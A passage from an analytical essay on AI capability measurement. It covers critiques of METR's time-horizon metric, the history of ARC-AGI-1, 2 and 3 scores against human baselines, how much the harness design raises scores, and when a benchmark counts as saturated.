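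Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty. In METR's data, tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They still found that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole set, and they don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they estimated the models' abilities without assuming a straight-line relationship, the results, once rescaled, almost matched METR's original chart.

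They also found that repeated runs agree more often than the standard curve implies. When one model attempted the same task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in about 83% of cases, compared with a predicted 60%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore tends to complete about half of two-hour tasks reliably and fail the rest reliably, for reasons that human time doesn't capture, rather than having an even chance on each task.

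The longest horizons are the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against taking Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and their human times were more often guesses. METR has responded by adding longer tasks, but those are the most expensive to test on people. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that measurement is getting harder.

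Outside software, the time a task takes people can be only weakly related to whether models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own test on video understanding, where the correlation was low, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to the length of tasks it can handle in other fields.

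### What time and pass rate each capture

A pass rate can't distinguish between tasks that everyone completes. If every engineer can fix one bug in five minutes and another in five hours, both have a pass rate of 100%, although the second is likely to be much harder for a model. The time people take has no such ceiling, which is a large advantage when models already complete nearly all short tasks.

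Pass rates show how many people fail a task, which completion times leave out. If ten people try a task and two finish in an hour, METR's method gives it the same human time as a task that all ten finish in an hour. The first task probably needs an insight that most people miss, while the second may only need an hour's steady work. Reporting only the times of successful attempts would discard most of the information from benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2, where the average attempt takes a few minutes and people fail about 40% of the time.

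The time people take and their pass rates can also change together, as they did between the easier and harder halves of ARC-AGI-1. The H-ARC data include both measures for all 800 public puzzles, so researchers could use the data to test which better predicts model failures when the other is held constant.

Both measures need a clear definition of success, which is hard to give for work that depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The time a person took on the same assignment would be a poor measure of its difficulty unless the person's design was any good, and people may disagree about that too.

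## Model scores over time against the human line

How hard people found each version of ARC-AGI did not predict how long models would take to outscore the average person. Models took about five years on the first version, eight months on the second and five months on the third, which people are the least likely to finish. The exact times depend on which human score one compares models with, and on the third version they also depend on the harness.

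### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, used brute-force search and scored about 20% on the private set. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Specialised contest entries scored higher than these models but improved slowly, and ARC Prize announced on its *Blog* only in July 2024 that one had passed 40%.

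In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, within ARC Prize's compute limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this model on the public training puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed ten models with the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, and no system on the leaderboard scored above 5% that spring. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per task by ARC Prize's count. IntuitionLabs says that on 5 December 2025 ARC Prize reported a score of 54% for a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's software has a model write code to solve each puzzle, then runs the code, fixes its errors and combines the results of several runs.

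Models soon scored higher without Poetiq's help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% in February 2026. OpenAI reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. ARC Prize's results show 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, caught up within a year. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with four graphics processors and twelve hours. That leaderboard uses ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, so this score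 isn't directly comparable with Chen's.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses RHAE scores, which reward efficiency as well as success. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark on 25 March 2026, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By comparison, GPT-5.5 solved about 85% of ARC-AGI-2.

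Claude Opus 4.8 set the next record, 1.5%, with a new default prompt. The prompt, linked from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, explicitly invites the model to carry notes from one move to the next. The new prompt could account for some of the rise, which was only about one point.

After that, scores climbed quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November.

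Small offline systems also did well on the games. The contest winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and Frieder reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours.

### When models passed people

The table compares these scores with several human lines. The times run from each version's release.

| Human line | Level | First score listed here to reach it | Time from release |
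|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, average crowd worker | 60% to 64% | o3 preview, 75.7%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-1, panel score in ARC Prize's launch table | 98% | Claude Fable 5, 98.5%, June 2026 | At most 6½ years |
| ARC-AGI-2, low estimate of the average | 53% | Poetiq's system, 54%, December 2025 | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, average in the launch table | 60% | Claude Opus 4.6, 68.8%, February 2026 | At most 11 months |
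| ARC-AGI-2, panel score | 100% | None (best is 95.8%) | Over 20 months so far |
| ARC-AGI-3, estimated average tester | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, either harness, September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, median efficiency reference | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapter only, November 2026 | Nearly 8 months |

Models passed the estimated human average on ARC-AGI-2 within eight months, but they still haven't passed the human panel score. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses an estimate of 53% for the human average. Poetiq's 54% in December beat that by only about one puzzle out of 120, so a slightly higher estimate would give a later date. But every plausible estimate is below Opus 4.6's 68.8%, so the choice of estimate changes the date by only about two months. The panel score is a poor baseline for a single model, since a fair comparison would be between a panel of people and a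 panel of models.

The official model scores come from the harder private games, where people would probably average less than 48%. If they averaged below 30%, Opus 5 would have passed the human average in July.

A spending limit can also change the date on which a model counts as having reached a given score. The o3 preview passed the 85% contest target only in the configuration that exceeded the compute limit. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page still showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every GPT-6 Astra run that ARC Prize published in September cost more than $17,000.

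### Fewer actions than the median player

On ARC-AGI-3, models have also beaten people at efficiency, which is separate from finishing the games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The reference leaves out players who never completed the level, so these figures understate the model's lead over people in general.

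This result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could win. It found instead that frontier models tend either to infer a game's rules incorrectly or to play about as efficiently as people. This pattern would help explain why scores rose so suddenly, because RHAE gives very little credit to a model that is still exploring and nearly full credit once it has inferred the rules.

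### Why the later versions fell faster

Much of the difference between five years and eight months comes from when each version was released. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and language models scored between 0% and 5% on it for more than four years. OpenAI's models then went from 5% to 75.7% within 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score went from under 5% to 54% in about seven months of 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, it went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Once scores began to climb, they rose at about the same pace on the first two versions and clearly faster only on the third.

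Effort on the benchmarks also grew. ARC-AGI-1 attracted little attention until the prize began in 2024. At the end of that year, ARC Prize wrote that its big surprise was how many well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on the benchmark. The 2025 contest had 1,455 teams, and Faisal counts 8,466 across the two contests of 2026.

General progress is the most obvious explanation for the rest. The models that did well on the games also improved on very different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A model that improved that much elsewhere would probably have improved on ARC-AGI-3 too.

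Training on similar tasks has helped on the grid puzzles. The winners of the 2025 contest generated artificial puzzles to train a model of only four billion parameters, then trained it further during the test. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than half the average person's score. A model that small can't have much general knowledge or reasoning ability, so most of its score must come from practice on ARC-style puzzles.

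Large models show signs of such practice too. ARC-AGI files store each colour as a digit, and ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that some models used the right colours in their reasoning without being told which digit meant which colour. They had presumably seen ARC puzzles in training. This weakens the claim that the format was new to them, though it doesn't mean that they had seen the hidden puzzles.

Studying the public ARC-AGI-3 games is less useful preparation for the private ones, but developers can still write similar games and train models on them. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much such training contributed to them.

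### How much the harness adds

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a harness can limit a model's performance. In the official harness of July 2026, the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that the model was working out the game again each time. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

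OpenAI changed one setting to retain the model's private reasoning and another to replace dropped messages with a summary (compaction). The model no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output.

The effect is just as large for later models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
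| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness. It must have been the adapter, because the model's Standard score is much lower. The top two models change order depending on the harness, with Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the Standard harness and trailing it by two with the adapter.

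The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and at most 99.9% at any setting. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With reasoning switched off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Preserved reasoning is unlikely to explain that gain, since there should have been little or none to preserve. Better handling of the long conversation is a more likely cause.

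The models still account for more of the year's progress than the harness does. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the score rose by about 55 points with the Standard harness. With reasoning retained, it rose by about 62 points, from 38.3% on the public games to 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. Switching harnesses added 25 points for the older model and 37 for the newer one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's setup wasn't identical to ARC Prize's adapter, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

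GPT-6's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's official 7.8% were obtained with different harnesses, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to that comparison and treats the rise to 62.7% as the one the benchmark supports. That rise is the right measure of progress under ARC Prize's official conditions.

Custom harnesses can raise scores even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. In July their system scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games with the official harness. Part of that gap comes from the public games being easier and from adding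 a second model. Zeng and colleagues used Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which also gave the system a second chance that human players didn't get.

A month later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. If custom harnesses count, models passed the average person on the public games in July, four months after release.

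### A model with a memory or without one

A harness that keeps the model's memory gives a better comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Someone who forgot their reasoning after every move, and had to continue from only a list of moves and a few notes, would surely finish fewer games than ARC Prize's testers did.

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard harness as well, which is meant to compare models through the same minimal interface, without settings that each company has tuned for its own product. ARC Prize also says that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with it. But a common interface can suit some models better than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an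 older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

The adapter doesn't perfectly match human memory either. A model can hold long stretches of the game in its context word for word, while a person has to rely on a rough impression. The testers also had no scratch pad, whereas even the Standard harness gives models written notes. I expect a scratch pad would help people less than a working memory helps a model, but nobody seems to have tested people with one.

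Harnesses that let a model write and run code differ more from the conditions of the human test. In one, GPT-6 Astra built a maze solver for the game tu93, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize says such results reflect the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter. A comparable human test would give programmers a laptop and enough time to use it.

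Models and human testers also differ in cost under either harness. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model and labels the harness. This is better than choosing one, since the Standard score is more useful for comparing models with each other and the adapter score for comparing a model with a person.

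### Passing people is not saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates systems, regardless of the human average. When models passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2, they still missed a third or more of the puzzles. The best score has since risen another 27 points from Opus 4.6's 68.8%, and the benchmark measured all of that improvement.

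ARC-AGI-1 is saturated for the best models. Ten are tied at 98.5%, although they clearly differ in ability. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%, and the seven with ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 35% to 100% on that test. The tie also suggests that they may be failing the same tasks, which would be worth checking for errors in the answer key.

ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated by the best models but is still useful for comparing lower-scoring ones. The top five models are within two points of one another, or two to three puzzles out of 120, so their order could easily be due to luck. Smaller and cheaper models released in October and November 2026 score from 1.9% to 81.7%.

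A benchmark can saturate below its human line. The panel score on ARC-AGI-2 is 100%, but ambiguous puzzles could set a lower ceiling for any single solver, including a model, however capable it is. A score of 95.8% may already be close to that ceiling.

On ARC-AGI-3, saturation depends on the harness. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Astra had reached the ceiling, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ARC Prize lists under the same date, scored 35%, so the games still easily separated Astra from other models. The description fitted by mid-November, when models from three companies had scored above 97%. With the Standard harness, however, the games still separate three models from the same companies, which scored 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2%.
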